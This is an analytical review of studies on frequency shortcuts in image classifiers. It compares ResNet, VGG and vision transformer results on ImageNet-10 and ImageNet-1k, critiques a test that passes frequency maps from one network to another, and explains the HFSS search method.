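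All three networks have a shortcut for container ship, which makes it the most likely to come from the photographs. The results for zebra and airliner differ between networks. ResNet50, which is larger than ResNet18, lacks the smaller network's zebra shortcut but has one for airliner instead. Wang and colleagues infer that a larger network does not necessarily avoid shortcuts, and that what the networks have in common likely comes from the data. But all three networks trained on the same photographs with the same settings, so the data alone cannot explain why one depends on a small set of zebra frequencies and another does not. The difference could be due to architecture or chance, since the results include only one set of figures per network and don't show how much they would vary if the same network were trained again.

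Abello and colleagues tested whole frequency bands and found a stronger role for the data. They trained three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on small photographs, house numbers, faces and animals. The pattern of important bands changed radically from one image set to another. It changed slightly in scale but not in shape between architectures, and hardly at all with network depth. They tested no transformers, and a network's sensitivity to broad bands is weak evidence of whether it has learned a narrow shortcut for one class.

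### Changing only the training images

Wang and colleagues also trained one architecture, ResNet18, with three kinds of data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied. AutoAugment applies combinations of changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, chosen by an automatic search. AugMix blends several altered copies of the same image. SIN training adds stylised images. The test photographs stayed the same. Each column in the table comes from a network tested with its own top-5% maps, and the averages cover all ten classes.

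| | No augmentation | AutoAugment | AugMix | SIN training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.46 / 0.13 |
| Siamese cat | 0.80 / 0.04 | 0.22 / 0.01 | 0.34 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.55 |
| Ox | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Golden retriever | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.08 |
| Zebra | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.01 | 0.06 / 0.00 |
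| Container ship | 0.54 / 0.19 | 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| Average | 0.29 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Average TPR, unfiltered | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

SIN training made the largest difference. The number of filtered container ships that ResNet18 recognised fell from 27 of 50 to 3, while the number of Siamese cats rose from 40 to 49. The SIN-trained network also labelled 246 of the 450 filtered images without a cat as "siamese cat". The two networks were almost equally accurate on unfiltered photographs, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal that they depended on different frequencies.

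The direction of the change fits Wang and colleagues' description of the container ship shortcut as texture and the Siamese cat shortcut as shape. Stylised images scramble texture but preserve shape, so the cat's cue still predicts its label while the ship's no longer does. Siamese cats already stood out at low frequencies in the average spectra, and the networks' maps for that class contain more low frequencies. With texture less useful, these frequencies became relatively more useful for classification.

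Among the results for convolutional networks, this is the best evidence that training images influence which shortcuts form. The filters, layers and test photographs were the same, but the shortcuts still moved from one class to another. The comparison never varies the architecture, so it does not show that architecture is unimportant. The maps also differ between columns. A TPR of 0.06 for container ship means that the SIN-trained network cannot recognise ships from the frequencies it ranks highest, but it might still recognise them from those in the original network's map. Testing every network with every other network's maps would settle this, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test for the convolutional networks.

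AugMix nearly removed the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ship, where the TPR rose to 0.88 and the FPR to 0.24. AutoAugment lowered both rates for both classes, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy by six percentage points. Averaging over classes can hide such differences. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) averages the TPR and FPR over the ten classes to score how many shortcuts a ResNet-18 uses, and reports that earlier augmentations led to more of them. The figures from Wang and colleagues support this only in part, because the average FPR rises with AugMix and SIN training but the average TPR falls.

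The 2024 paper also proposes two augmentations that alter the frequencies of training images. Together they reduced the score, but each one alone increased it. The paper explains one of these increases by noting that the augmentation disturbs only low frequencies, so the network may learn shortcuts from the high ones. If so, removing one cue from the data can lead the network to rely on the next simplest cue.

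A more direct approach is to use the maps in training. In *DFM-X*, the Twente group filtered some training images of each class with the maps of other classes, so that, for example, trucks also appeared with only the frequencies that dominate for cats. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, filtering half the training images raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images from 77.5% to 81.4% and left its accuracy on clean images at about 92%. The maps came from a ResNet18, on the assumption that shortcuts in the data do not depend on architecture. They also helped a ResNet34, whose accuracy on corrupted images rose from 79.8% to 82.3% when 30% of the images were filtered. This would be a small sign of transfer between convolutional networks if random masks gave no such benefit, but the paper does not compare the maps with random masks. It also does not repeat the TPR and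 FPR test to see whether the shortcuts had weakened.

### How much depends on the cut-off

The 5% cut-off is a choice, and the supplement by Wang and colleagues also gives results for 1% and 10%. At 224 × 224 pixels, keeping 1%, 5% or 10% of the frequencies leaves about 500, 2,500 or 5,000 components. The larger maps contain the smaller ones because all three come from the same ranking.

| Network and class | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
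|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Siamese cat | 0.84 / 0.11 | 0.80 / 0.04 | 0.92 / 0.06 |
| ResNet18, zebra | 0.38 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.90 / 0.12 |
| ResNet18, container ship | 0.40 / 0.15 | 0.54 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.23 |
| ResNet50, zebra | 0.12 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.12 / 0.04 |
| VGG16, container ship | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.82 / 0.14 |
| VGG16, ox | 0.76 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
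| AutoAugment, Siamese cat | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.01 | 0.66 / 0.13 |
| AugMix, container ship | 0.94 / 0.64 | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.90 / 0.20 |
| SIN training, Siamese cat | 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.98 / 0.55 | 0.88 / 0.10 |
| SIN training, ox | 0.74 / 0.40 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.39 |
| SIN training, container ship | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.08 / 0.07 |

At 1%, ResNet18 appears to have a shortcut for Siamese cat and a much weaker one for zebra. At 5% and 10%, the shortcut appears to be for zebra. AutoAugment looks like a fairly good remedy at 5%, but at 10% the network trained with it has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR for Siamese cat than the original ResNet18 had for zebra at 1%. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1, six combinations of network and class count as shortcuts at 1%, seven at 5% and eight at 10%. Only container ship with AugMix and Siamese cat with SIN training count as shortcuts at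 all three cut-offs.

Some comparisons do not depend on choosing 5% as the cut-off. At every cut-off, SIN training lowers the TPR for container ship from at least 0.40 in the original ResNet18 to at most 0.08. ResNet50's low scores for zebra are equally stable, so its difference from ResNet18 also holds across cut-offs.

The SIN-trained network's results are strangest for ox. It recognises 37 of 50 oxen from the top 1% of frequencies, 3 from the top 5% and 47 from the top 10%. The top 5% includes the top 1%, so the added frequencies must push the network towards other answers, and those added between 5% and 10% must push it back. A ranking that scores frequencies one at a time cannot capture such effects. Wang and colleagues took the maps for their transformer test from this network at the 5% cut-off, where it recognised almost no oxen or container ships.

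## What happens when the convolutional network's frequency maps are given to a transformer

To test whether shortcuts transfer to a transformer, Wang and colleagues trained one, ViT-B, on ImageNet-10. They reused the ten top-5% frequency maps they had computed for the SIN-trained ResNet18 instead of making new ones for ViT-B. They filtered the test set with each map and tested ViT-B on the ten resulting copies.

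The SIN-trained network is an odd source for the frequency maps because it had little to transfer for most classes. Wang and colleagues don't explain the choice. At the 5% cut-off, the network had a clear shortcut only for Siamese cat, and in six of the ten classes it recognised at most 5 of the 50 images from the frequencies in its own maps. The ordinary ResNet18, by contrast, had shortcuts for zebra and container ship.

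### Results for the ten classes

The table compares the two networks on the same filtered images. Each pair of rates lists the TPR, then the FPR, and arrows run from ResNet18 to ViT-B. Wang and colleagues published only the rates for each class, so the counts come from applying those rates to a test set with 50 images per class. The last column is the TPR minus the FPR. Zero means that the network is as likely to give the label to an image from another class as to an image from the class itself.

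| Class | ResNet18 (SIN) | ViT-B | Correct, of 50 | False alarms, of 450 | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.46 / 0.13 | 0.34 / 0.19 | 23 → 17 | 57 → 87 | 0.33 → 0.15 |
| Wagon | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Humming bird | 0.18 / 0.01 | 0.28 / 0.01 | 9 → 14 | 5 → 3 | 0.17 → 0.27 |
| Siamese cat | 0.98 / 0.55 | 0.82 / 0.22 | 49 → 41 | 246 → 99 | 0.43 → 0.60 |
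| Ox | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.44 / 0.08 | 3 → 22 | 23 → 36 | 0.01 → 0.36 |
| Golden retriever | 0.60 / 0.08 | 0.72 / 0.06 | 30 → 36 | 37 → 26 | 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Tailed frog | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 6 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Zebra | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.03 | 3 → 23 | 1 → 13 | 0.06 → 0.43 |
| Container ship | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.92 / 0.25 | 3 → 46 | 28 → 111 | 0.00 → 0.67 |
| Trailer truck | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.03 | 5 → 30 | 6 → 15 | 0.09 → 0.57 |
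| Average or total | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.46 / 0.09 | 125 → 231 | 404 → 397 | 0.16 → 0.37 |

Wang and colleagues find shortcuts in ViT-B for two classes, Siamese cat and container ship. They conclude that ViT-B can use shortcuts learned by the SIN-trained ResNet18, and that frequency shortcuts are "data-driven and can be transferred between models". They add that a large network can still use shortcuts, since ViT-B has many more parameters than ResNet18.

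The Siamese cat result fits this conclusion. Both networks can recognise the cat from these frequencies and are misled by them, though the transformer is misled much less. Still, the cat may be an easy case for almost any network. The ordinary ResNet18 and VGG16 recognised 40 and 33 of the cats from their own maps, so ViT-B's success may have little to do with which network the map came from.

### The source had no ship shortcut to pass on

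The transformer's most striking result is on container ships, but it isn't a case of transfer from the source network. Given its own ship map, the SIN-trained ResNet18 recognised 3 of 50 ships and labelled 28 of the 450 other images as ships, about 6% of each group, so it could not tell ships from other images. ViT-B recognised 46 ships from the same frequencies, more than any of the six convolutional networks did with its own 5% map.

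ViT-B recognised ships from frequencies that were not enough for the SIN-trained ResNet18 to recognise them. ResNet18 may well recognise ships from some other small set of frequencies that the ranking missed, but ViT-B was not given that set. The ranking does miss some shortcuts. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) compares it with a newer search method on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-10. With the older maps, that network recognised none of the oxen and 16% of the zebras. With maps from the newer method, it recognised 76% and 78%, although the two kinds of map may not keep the same share of frequencies.

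ViT-B also did far better than the source network on trailer truck, zebra and ox. The supplement by Wang and colleagues gives the source network's scores with smaller and larger maps, which helps to sort these cases.

| Class | ResNet18 (SIN), top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% | ViT-B, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ox | 0.74 / 0.40 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.08 |
| Zebra | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.46 / 0.03 |
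| Container ship | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.92 / 0.25 |
| Trailer truck | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.12 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.03 |

For zebra, the source network catches up once it has 10% of the frequencies, so the transformer may need fewer of them. The ox comparison depends almost entirely on the cut-off. ResNet18 beats ViT-B's 0.44 with both the smaller and the larger map, and only the 5% map makes it look unable to recognise the class. The SIN-trained source network recognises almost no ships or trucks at any cut-off, which suggests that ViT-B picks up something in those images that the source network does not use.

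### How closely the two networks agree

The four classes in the second table account for the whole difference between the networks. ResNet18 recognised 14 of their 200 images and ViT-B recognised 121. In the other six classes, ResNet18 recognised 111 of 300 images and ViT-B recognised 110, and the scores for individual classes are fairly close too. This exaggerates the agreement, because leaving out the classes with the largest gaps is bound to make the rest look similar, but it does show where the networks differ.

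Across all ten classes, the two networks' TPRs correlate at 0.50. With only ten points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be anything from none to a strong one. The correlation also depends heavily on a few classes. It rises to 0.73 without container ship and falls to 0.32 without Siamese cat. Leaving out both wagon and tailed frog, which neither network recognises, lowers it to 0.33. Shared failure on two classes is weak evidence of a shared shortcut, especially as none of the six convolutional networks had recognised any wagons from their own 5% maps.

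The two networks' FPRs agree somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.64 across the ten classes and 0.75 without Siamese cat. The airliner map produces many false alarms in both networks, while the wagon and humming bird maps produce very few in either. One possible reason is that each map makes all the pictures filtered through it look alike. If a map consists largely of frequencies running in a few directions, even a frog becomes a pattern of bands in those directions. The two networks could then make the same mistake because of this similarity, even if they hadn't learned the same rule during training.

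ViT-B gives nearly twice as many correct answers as ResNet18 with about the same number of false alarms (397 against 404 over the ten copies of the test set), so its better scores do not come from using the labels more freely. The features it finds in the filtered images often do distinguish one class from another, which makes it doubtful that "shortcut" is the right word for some of the results. For example, the transformer labelled 30 of the 50 filtered trucks correctly and made only 15 false alarms, so two-thirds of its "trailer truck" answers were right. The filter may have left enough of the truck for the model to recognise it.

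### How many shortcuts depends on the rule

Unlike the 2023 paper, the 2025 paper leaves out the FPR and marks a class as having a strong shortcut if its TPR is at least 0.6. Under that rule, ViT-B has four strong shortcuts (Siamese cat, golden retriever, container ship and trailer truck), while the source network has two (Siamese cat and golden retriever).

Under both rules, every shortcut in the source network also appears in the transformer (one of one under the 2023 rule, two of two under the 2025 rule), but only half of the transformer's shortcuts appear in the source network. These counts are too small to settle whether shortcuts transfer. They could also easily change, because trucks for ViT-B and golden retrievers for ResNet18 both sit exactly on the 0.6 threshold, and one more wrong answer would remove either from the list.

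### Two things changed at once

A comparison between a convolutional network and a transformer should use the same training images for both. As far as the paper shows, the images differ here. The convolutional network that supplied the maps was trained partly on stylised images, while the paper says only that ViT-B was trained on ImageNet-10. The scores on the ship map illustrate this problem.

| Scores on the SIN-trained network's ship map | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained with stylised images |
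|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | not reported | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| ViT-B | 0.92 / 0.25 | not reported |

The two filled cells differ in both architecture and training, so either could explain the gap. Separating them requires a result for at least one of the empty cells. If the ordinary ResNet18 also recognises ships from this map, the training images explain the gap. If it doesn't, the architecture probably matters.

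There is reason to expect the ordinary ResNet18 to do fairly well. Like ResNet50 and VGG16, which were also trained on ordinary photographs, it had a ship shortcut on its own map. The SIN-trained network's ship map may contain much of the same cue, because the highest-ranked frequencies are mainly those of horizontal and vertical lines, where container ships stand out. Filtered ships probably keep much of this line structure. A network trained on ordinary photographs could use it even if a network that had learned not to rely on texture did not.

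If this is right, the ship result supports a different version of the 2023 conclusion. The transformer would share its cue with the convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs, and the source network would be the exception. That would still suggest that the photographs supply the shortcut, and it would arguably be better evidence than the cat result, because the same architecture loses the shortcut when the training images change. However, this argument depends on an unpublished score. It also doesn't work for trailer truck, where ViT-B recognised 30 of the 50 images, while the three networks trained on ordinary photographs recognised 3, 5 and 11 from their own maps.

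The transformer's training is also uncertain. The paper's appendix gives settings for the ResNets and VGG16 on ImageNet-10 (200 passes through the data, 16 images at a time, with a starting learning rate of 0.01) but none for ViT-B. There is no information on whether ViT-B started from random weights or from weights already trained on a larger collection. Full ImageNet has up to 1,300 training photographs per class, so ten classes would give at most about 13,000. That is very few for training a transformer from random weights, so engineers often start from pretrained ones. A pretrained ViT-B would already have features learned from many other classes, and what it recognised in the filtered images might depend more on those features than on ImageNet-10 or attention.

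### Greater tolerance of missing frequencies

ViT-B may simply be better at classifying images when most of their content has been removed. A network with this ability would score well on many filtered images without sharing any particular shortcut with the source network.

On average, ViT-B recognised 46% of the filtered images, although the maps came from another network. None of the six convolutional networks recognised more than 29% with its own maps, which should have given it an advantage. Part of this gap may come from the quality of the maps. In the 2025 comparison, ResNet50's average TPR rose from 0.21 with the older maps to 0.57 with the new ones. A convolutional network can evidently match ViT-B's 46% using a small set of frequencies if the set is well chosen.

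*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) offers more direct evidence of tolerance to missing frequencies, though with simpler filters. When the researchers removed high frequencies, accuracy fell more sharply for convolutional networks than for transformers. One ResNet-50 was more accurate than the transformer ViT-L/16 when the filter let through a wide range of frequencies, but less accurate when the range was narrow. When they removed low frequencies, the transformers' accuracy fell most steeply. A transformer's tolerance depends on which frequencies are missing. Photographs have most of their amplitude at low frequencies, and the ranking probably favours frequencies with high amplitude, so the maps from ResNet18 may happen to keep the frequencies a transformer uses best.

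General tolerance cannot explain the whole pattern, because the transformer's results vary so much between classes. It recognised 46 ships but only one wagon and one frog from maps of the same size. It did worse than the source network on Siamese cats and airliners, though the difference on airliners, 17 against 23 of 50, is small enough to be chance. Tolerance probably raises the transformer's scores only where a map keeps something useful. For the cat, a shared cue and greater tolerance may both contribute, and the published scores aren't enough to separate their effects.

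### A default answer for strange images

Like the convolutional networks, the transformer may have a default label, "container ship", which it assigns to any image it can't recognize.

Research on unfamiliar images gives this idea some support. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that, as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant. That constant tends to be close to the best prediction the network could make without looking at the image at all. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this best blind prediction can be worked out. If $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class *c*, and $q_c$ is the probability that the network always gives to that class, the average loss is smallest when the two are equal:

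$$\arg\min_{q}\Bigl(-\sum_{c}\pi_c\ln q_c\Bigr)=\pi$$

With ten classes of equal size, the best blind prediction is therefore 10% for each class. A network whose output drifts towards this gives the classes nearly equal probabilities, so a very small remaining difference can decide the label. The theory therefore allows for a default of "container ship" but doesn't predict that label. It does predict that the network's confidence should be low, but Wang and colleagues report only labels, so their results can't test this.

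A default toward one label could explain only some of the correct answers. In the copy made with the ship map, ViT-B gave the ship label to about a quarter of the images without ships. At that rate, it would have labelled about 12 of the 50 ship images correctly by luck. It labelled 46 correctly, so at least 34 of the correct answers need another explanation. By the same reasoning, luck would account for 11 of the 41 correct answers for Siamese cat and about 10 of the 17 for airliner. The airliner result is therefore the weakest among the three classes with many false alarms.

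If ViT-B answers "container ship" by default, its FPR for ships would be just as high with any other map. Counting the "container ship" labels in the other nine copies would test this. In the copy made with the frog map, for example, ViT-B answered "tailed frog" for only 7 of the 500 images. The other 493 got one of the remaining nine labels, and the published table doesn't show which. If about a quarter of them were "container ship", the ship map isn't responsible for the false alarms. This check needs no new training or images, because ViT-B has already labeled every copy.

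### Tests that could separate the explanations

The three explanations (a shared cue, greater tolerance and a default label) make different predictions. For container ship, they would be roughly as follows:

| Further test of ViT-B | Shared cue | Greater tolerance | Default label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter ships with a random map of the same size | few correct | many correct | about a quarter correct |
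| Filter other images with the other nine maps | few called ships | few called ships | about a quarter called ships |
| Delete only the ship map's frequencies from whole photographs of ships | fewer correct if the network relies on the cue | little change | little change |

The random map is the most important missing control. A purely random 5% of frequencies would mostly be weak, fine waves, and any network might fail on it. A fairer control would choose frequencies at random but keep the ship map's mixture of coarse and fine waves, or its total strength. ViT-B's score on the ship map would be much stronger evidence of transfer if it were clearly higher than its scores on about a hundred such maps.

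Unlike the published test, the last test in the table would show whether ViT-B relies on the map's frequencies. Even for Siamese cat, the class with the strongest evidence of a shared cue, ViT-B may use quite different frequencies when given the whole photograph.

Making maps for ViT-B itself would show how much its most important frequencies overlap with ResNet18's. Two maps that each keep a random 5% of 50,176 components would share about 125 of them by chance. Real maps would share more, since strong waves are likely to be important to both networks, so this comparison also needs a matched baseline. One could also use the new maps to test ResNet18 on the transformer's frequencies. If each network could use the other's maps, a common cue would be the natural explanation. If only the transformer could, tolerance would look more likely.

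The published results also omit ViT-B's scores on unfiltered photographs. Wang and colleagues give both sets of scores for each convolutional network. For example, one network recognises 48 zebras in whole photographs and 40 after filtering. Without the unfiltered scores, it is unclear how much filtering lowered ViT-B's scores. If ViT-B already called many unfiltered photographs "container ship", which is possible for a transformer trained on few images, some of the 111 false alarms would have nothing to do with frequencies.

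Finally, the results come from one trained ViT-B and one trained source network. The 95% interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.97 for ViT-B's 46 correct ships out of 50, and from 0.02 to 0.16 for ResNet18's 3, so a different sample of photographs would probably not close the gap. The effect of chance in training is harder to judge. Another ViT-B with different starting weights might favour a different class, and the ranking for ResNet18 might also change. Wang and colleagues have released code and data, so other groups could run many of these tests with modest resources.

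### Later work without a map swap

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment that gives a convolutional network's frequency maps to a transformer. In *DFM-X*, Wang and colleagues used ResNet18's maps only to train ResNets, so they did not test whether the maps carry over to a transformer.

The 2025 paper comes closer to providing the missing controls, though on a different data set. It reports a direct search for shortcuts in a ViT-B, with the search repeated three times for each network on the full ImageNet-1k. The only networks it reports training on ImageNet-10 are ResNets. Because the ImageNet-1k networks had already been trained by others, the repetitions vary only the random choices made during the search. They measure how stable the search is, but not how much two transformers trained in the same way would differ.

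*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* also reports that five runs of its search on the same CIFAR-10 task produced somewhat different maps, although the filtered images showed similar textures. The paper concludes that a shortcut corresponds to a spatial pattern and has no fixed set of frequencies. This complicates any future swap, because two networks could rely on the same pattern while their maps overlap only in part, and a receiving network could succeed with a map that keeps the pattern by accident. With the ships, the SIN-trained network's map might have preserved enough of the containers' straight edges for ViT-B to recognise, even though the SIN-trained network itself did not use them.

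## Whether ImageNet transformers have frequency shortcuts of their own

Wang and colleagues tested ViT-B only on another network's frequency maps, so their results don't show which small sets of frequencies would suit the transformer best. Finding those sets requires a search on the transformer itself, and the 2023 method is too slow for the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, a 2025 paper from the same group, estimates that the older method would take about 8,500 hours, almost a year. The paper introduces a faster method, hierarchical frequency shortcut search (HFSS), which takes about 220 hours per run. The group used HFSS on two convolutional networks and two transformers.

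### Searching from coarse to fine

HFSS tests whole sets of frequencies instead of single ones. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Divide the spectrum into a four-by-four grid of patches, each a block of neighbouring frequencies. (These have nothing to do with the image patches of a vision transformer.)
2. Choose 60% of the patches at random, and repeat this to get several hundred different sets.
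3. For each set, remove all other frequencies from the images of the class, run the network on them and record its loss.
4. Keep the sets with the lowest loss.
5. Halve the width of the patches, sample 60% of the smaller patches inside the surviving sets, and score the new sets in the same way.
6. Continue to the sixth stage and use the best remaining set as the class's dominant frequency map (DFM).

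The score of a set *S* for class *c* is the average loss over the class's images $X_c$:

$$L_c(S)=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}\ell(x_S,c)$$

Here $x_S$ is image *x* with only the frequencies in *S*, and a low score is good.

Each stage keeps 60% of what the previous stage kept, so a share of $0.6^k$ remains after *k* stages. On ImageNet-1k, the group sampled more sets in the later stages:

| Stage | Sets sampled | Share of frequencies kept |
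|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 60% |
| 2 | 500 | 36% |
| 3 | 500 | 22% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 13% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 6 | 2,000 | 5% |

The final maps are therefore about as large as the top-5% maps of 2023. The search tests 5,500 sets of frequencies, about a ninth as many as the 50,176 single frequencies in a 224 × 224 image. The search time falls further, to about 1/39, partly because HFSS computes the losses of different classes in parallel.

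### What joint scoring can find

Joint scoring accounts for redundancy between frequencies, which the 2023 method did not. In the zebra example, any 20 of the 40 neighbouring stripe frequencies were enough for recognition. In HFSS, these frequencies tend to fall into the same one or two patches. Any sampled set with those patches lets the network recognise the zebra, so it gets a low loss and goes on to the next stage. Later stages can then drop half of the 40 without harming recognition.

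However, HFSS tries only a small fraction of the possible sets. If each sample in the first stage takes ten of the sixteen patches, there are 8,008 possible sets. When a class depends on four particular patches, about 58 of 500 samples should contain all four. When it depends on eight, fewer than two should contain them all. HFSS should therefore be better at finding shortcuts concentrated in a few parts of the spectrum than ones scattered across it. In the second stage, there are about 63 billion ways to choose 24 of the 40 smaller patches.

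To check whether 500 sets were enough, the group tracked ResNet18's lowest loss as the number of sets grew. In the first two stages, the loss had mostly stopped falling by 500 sets. From the third stage on, it varied more between runs, and the group accepted that the search might miss some strong shortcuts. Weak shortcuts are much easier to find. On CIFAR-10, a search of only 70 sets found most of the weak shortcuts found by a search of 15,000, probably because many sets can produce the same weak shortcut.

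A low HFSS score therefore still does not prove that a network has no shortcut for a class, but the ImageNet-10 results show that it is better evidence than a low score from the 2023 method.

### What the 2023 maps missed

With HFSS maps, ResNet18 recognised 88% of the airliners, 90% of the oxen and 78% of the frogs in ImageNet-10, compared with 8%, 2% and 14% with its 2023 maps. The table gives the true positive rates (TPRs) of ResNet50 for all ten classes.

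| Class | 2023 maps | HFSS maps |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Wagon | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Humming bird | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Siamese cat | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Ox | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Golden retriever | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Tailed frog | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Zebra | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Container ship | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Trailer truck | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Under the 2025 rule (a TPR of at least 0.6), the number of strong shortcuts in ResNet50 rises from one to five. The 2023 maps were incomplete, and some conclusions drawn from them need to change.

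One of these concerns the zebra shortcut, which Wang and colleagues found in ResNet18 but not in ResNet50. With HFSS maps, ResNet50 recognises 78% of the zebras, almost exactly the share ResNet18 recognised with its 2023 map. The apparent difference between the networks came largely from the search method. This makes it more plausible that the zebra cue is in the photographs and that both networks learned it.

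The transformer test also used 2023 maps. ViT-B and the SIN-trained source network both failed on the frog map, but this may be because the map left out the useful frequencies rather than because the networks share a weakness. Ordinary ResNets can recognise many frogs from a small, well-chosen set of frequencies. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether ViT-B could use a convolutional network's frog cue.

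By contrast, ResNet50 recognises almost no wagon or trailer truck images with either kind of map, so it may need a broad range of frequencies for these classes. If so, it is harder to attribute ViT-B's success with trucks in the transfer test to a cue that the two designs share.

### Shortcut classes on ImageNet-1k

For ImageNet-1k, the group ran HFSS on ResNet18, ResNet50, ViT-B and CCT, a compact transformer. *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (2021) introduced CCT, which starts with a small block of convolutions instead of cutting the image into separate patches as a ViT does. The convolution windows can overlap, so the network keeps information about how neighbouring parts of the image fit together. The rest of the network uses attention, as in a ViT.

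The table shows how many of the thousand classes each network recognises from its own final maps, at five thresholds for the TPR. ImageNet-1k has 50 validation photographs per class, so a TPR of 0.1 means the network classifies five of them correctly, and 0.9 means 45.

| Network | At least 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
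| ViT-B | 520 | 183 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 408 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

ViT-B thus has its own small sets of frequencies that are enough to recognise some classes, and it has at least as many of them as the convolutional networks. For 54 classes, it recognises at least half the photographs from about 5% of the frequencies. It has clearly more such classes than the ResNets at low thresholds, but not at 0.7 and above, where only a handful of classes remain. CCT has the most at every threshold.

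These classes probably do not all have shortcuts. A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to five correct answers out of 50, far more than the average of 0.05 expected from guessing among a thousand labels. But a network that misses the other 45 photographs is very unlikely to rely on these frequencies alone when it classifies whole images with good accuracy. The counts at 0.1 probably show how many classes have some usable information in a small part of the spectrum. The counts at 0.5 or 0.6 are closer to the ordinary meaning of a shortcut.

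Şirin and colleagues define low-frequency shortcuts more strictly. A network has one only if it relies mostly on low frequencies and if removing some of them from the training and test images improves its ordinary accuracy. The HFSS counts involve no test of whether the frequencies do harm.

The number of shortcuts also depends on how many frequencies the maps keep. The next table uses a threshold of 0.5 and the maps from the last four stages.

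| Network | 22% kept | 13% kept | 8% kept | 5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 642 | 381 | 111 | 22 |
| ResNet50 | 782 | 457 | 174 | 33 |
| ViT-B | 820 | 633 | 225 | 54 |
| CCT | 890 | 755 | 442 | 142 |

According to the 2025 paper, images filtered to keep 22% of the frequencies look almost the same as the originals apart from some artefacts. Recognising them is hardly evidence of a shortcut. Yet the four networks rank in the same order as they do at 5%, and at most other combinations of map size and threshold. This suggests that the counts partly measure a general ability to cope with missing frequencies. ViT-B may have succeeded with the maps from ResNet18 because it copes better with missing frequencies, and these results make that explanation more likely.

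Strong shortcuts are much rarer on ImageNet-1k than on ImageNet-10. At the same TPR threshold of 0.6, ResNet50 had them for five of the ten classes in ImageNet-10 but only 18 of the thousand in ImageNet-1k. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that a harder classification problem would push networks further towards quick solutions. But a cue that separates zebras from nine other classes may not separate them from 999, which include other striped animals. A random guess is also right a hundred times as often with ten labels as with a thousand, so the same TPR is easier to reach on the smaller set. Results from ten-class experiments, including the transfer test, may therefore overstate how well a network trained on a wider range of classes can recognize them from a few frequencies.

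### "Window screen" and the missing false positive rate

For one ImageNet class, "window screen", the 2025 paper reports better recognition from the filtered images than from whole photographs. The screen's fine, regular mesh may explain this, since a regular pattern concentrates its energy in a few frequencies. Photographs of screens also tend to show whatever is behind them, such as a garden or a cat. A map that keeps the mesh and removes most of the rest would remove these competing objects.

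The other possibility is that "window screen" is a default label for strange images. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) gave a ResNet50 1,000 images of pure noise, and it labelled 78.8% of them "window screen". If a network gave that label to the same share of photographs filtered with the window screen map, it would get about 39 of the 50 screens right without recognising any of them. Its true positive rate would be 0.79, well above the threshold for a strong shortcut. It would also give the label to some 39,000 of the 49,950 other validation images.

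The false positive rate (FPR) would distinguish the two explanations, but HFSS does not use it. HFSS scores a map only on images of the class being tested, so a map that makes every picture look like a window screen can score as well as one that brings out the mesh in real screens. This could affect any class, because the search selects the map with the lowest loss, regardless of why the loss is low. Without the FPR, the counts include both classes that a network can distinguish using a few frequencies and classes that the filter itself pushes the network to predict.

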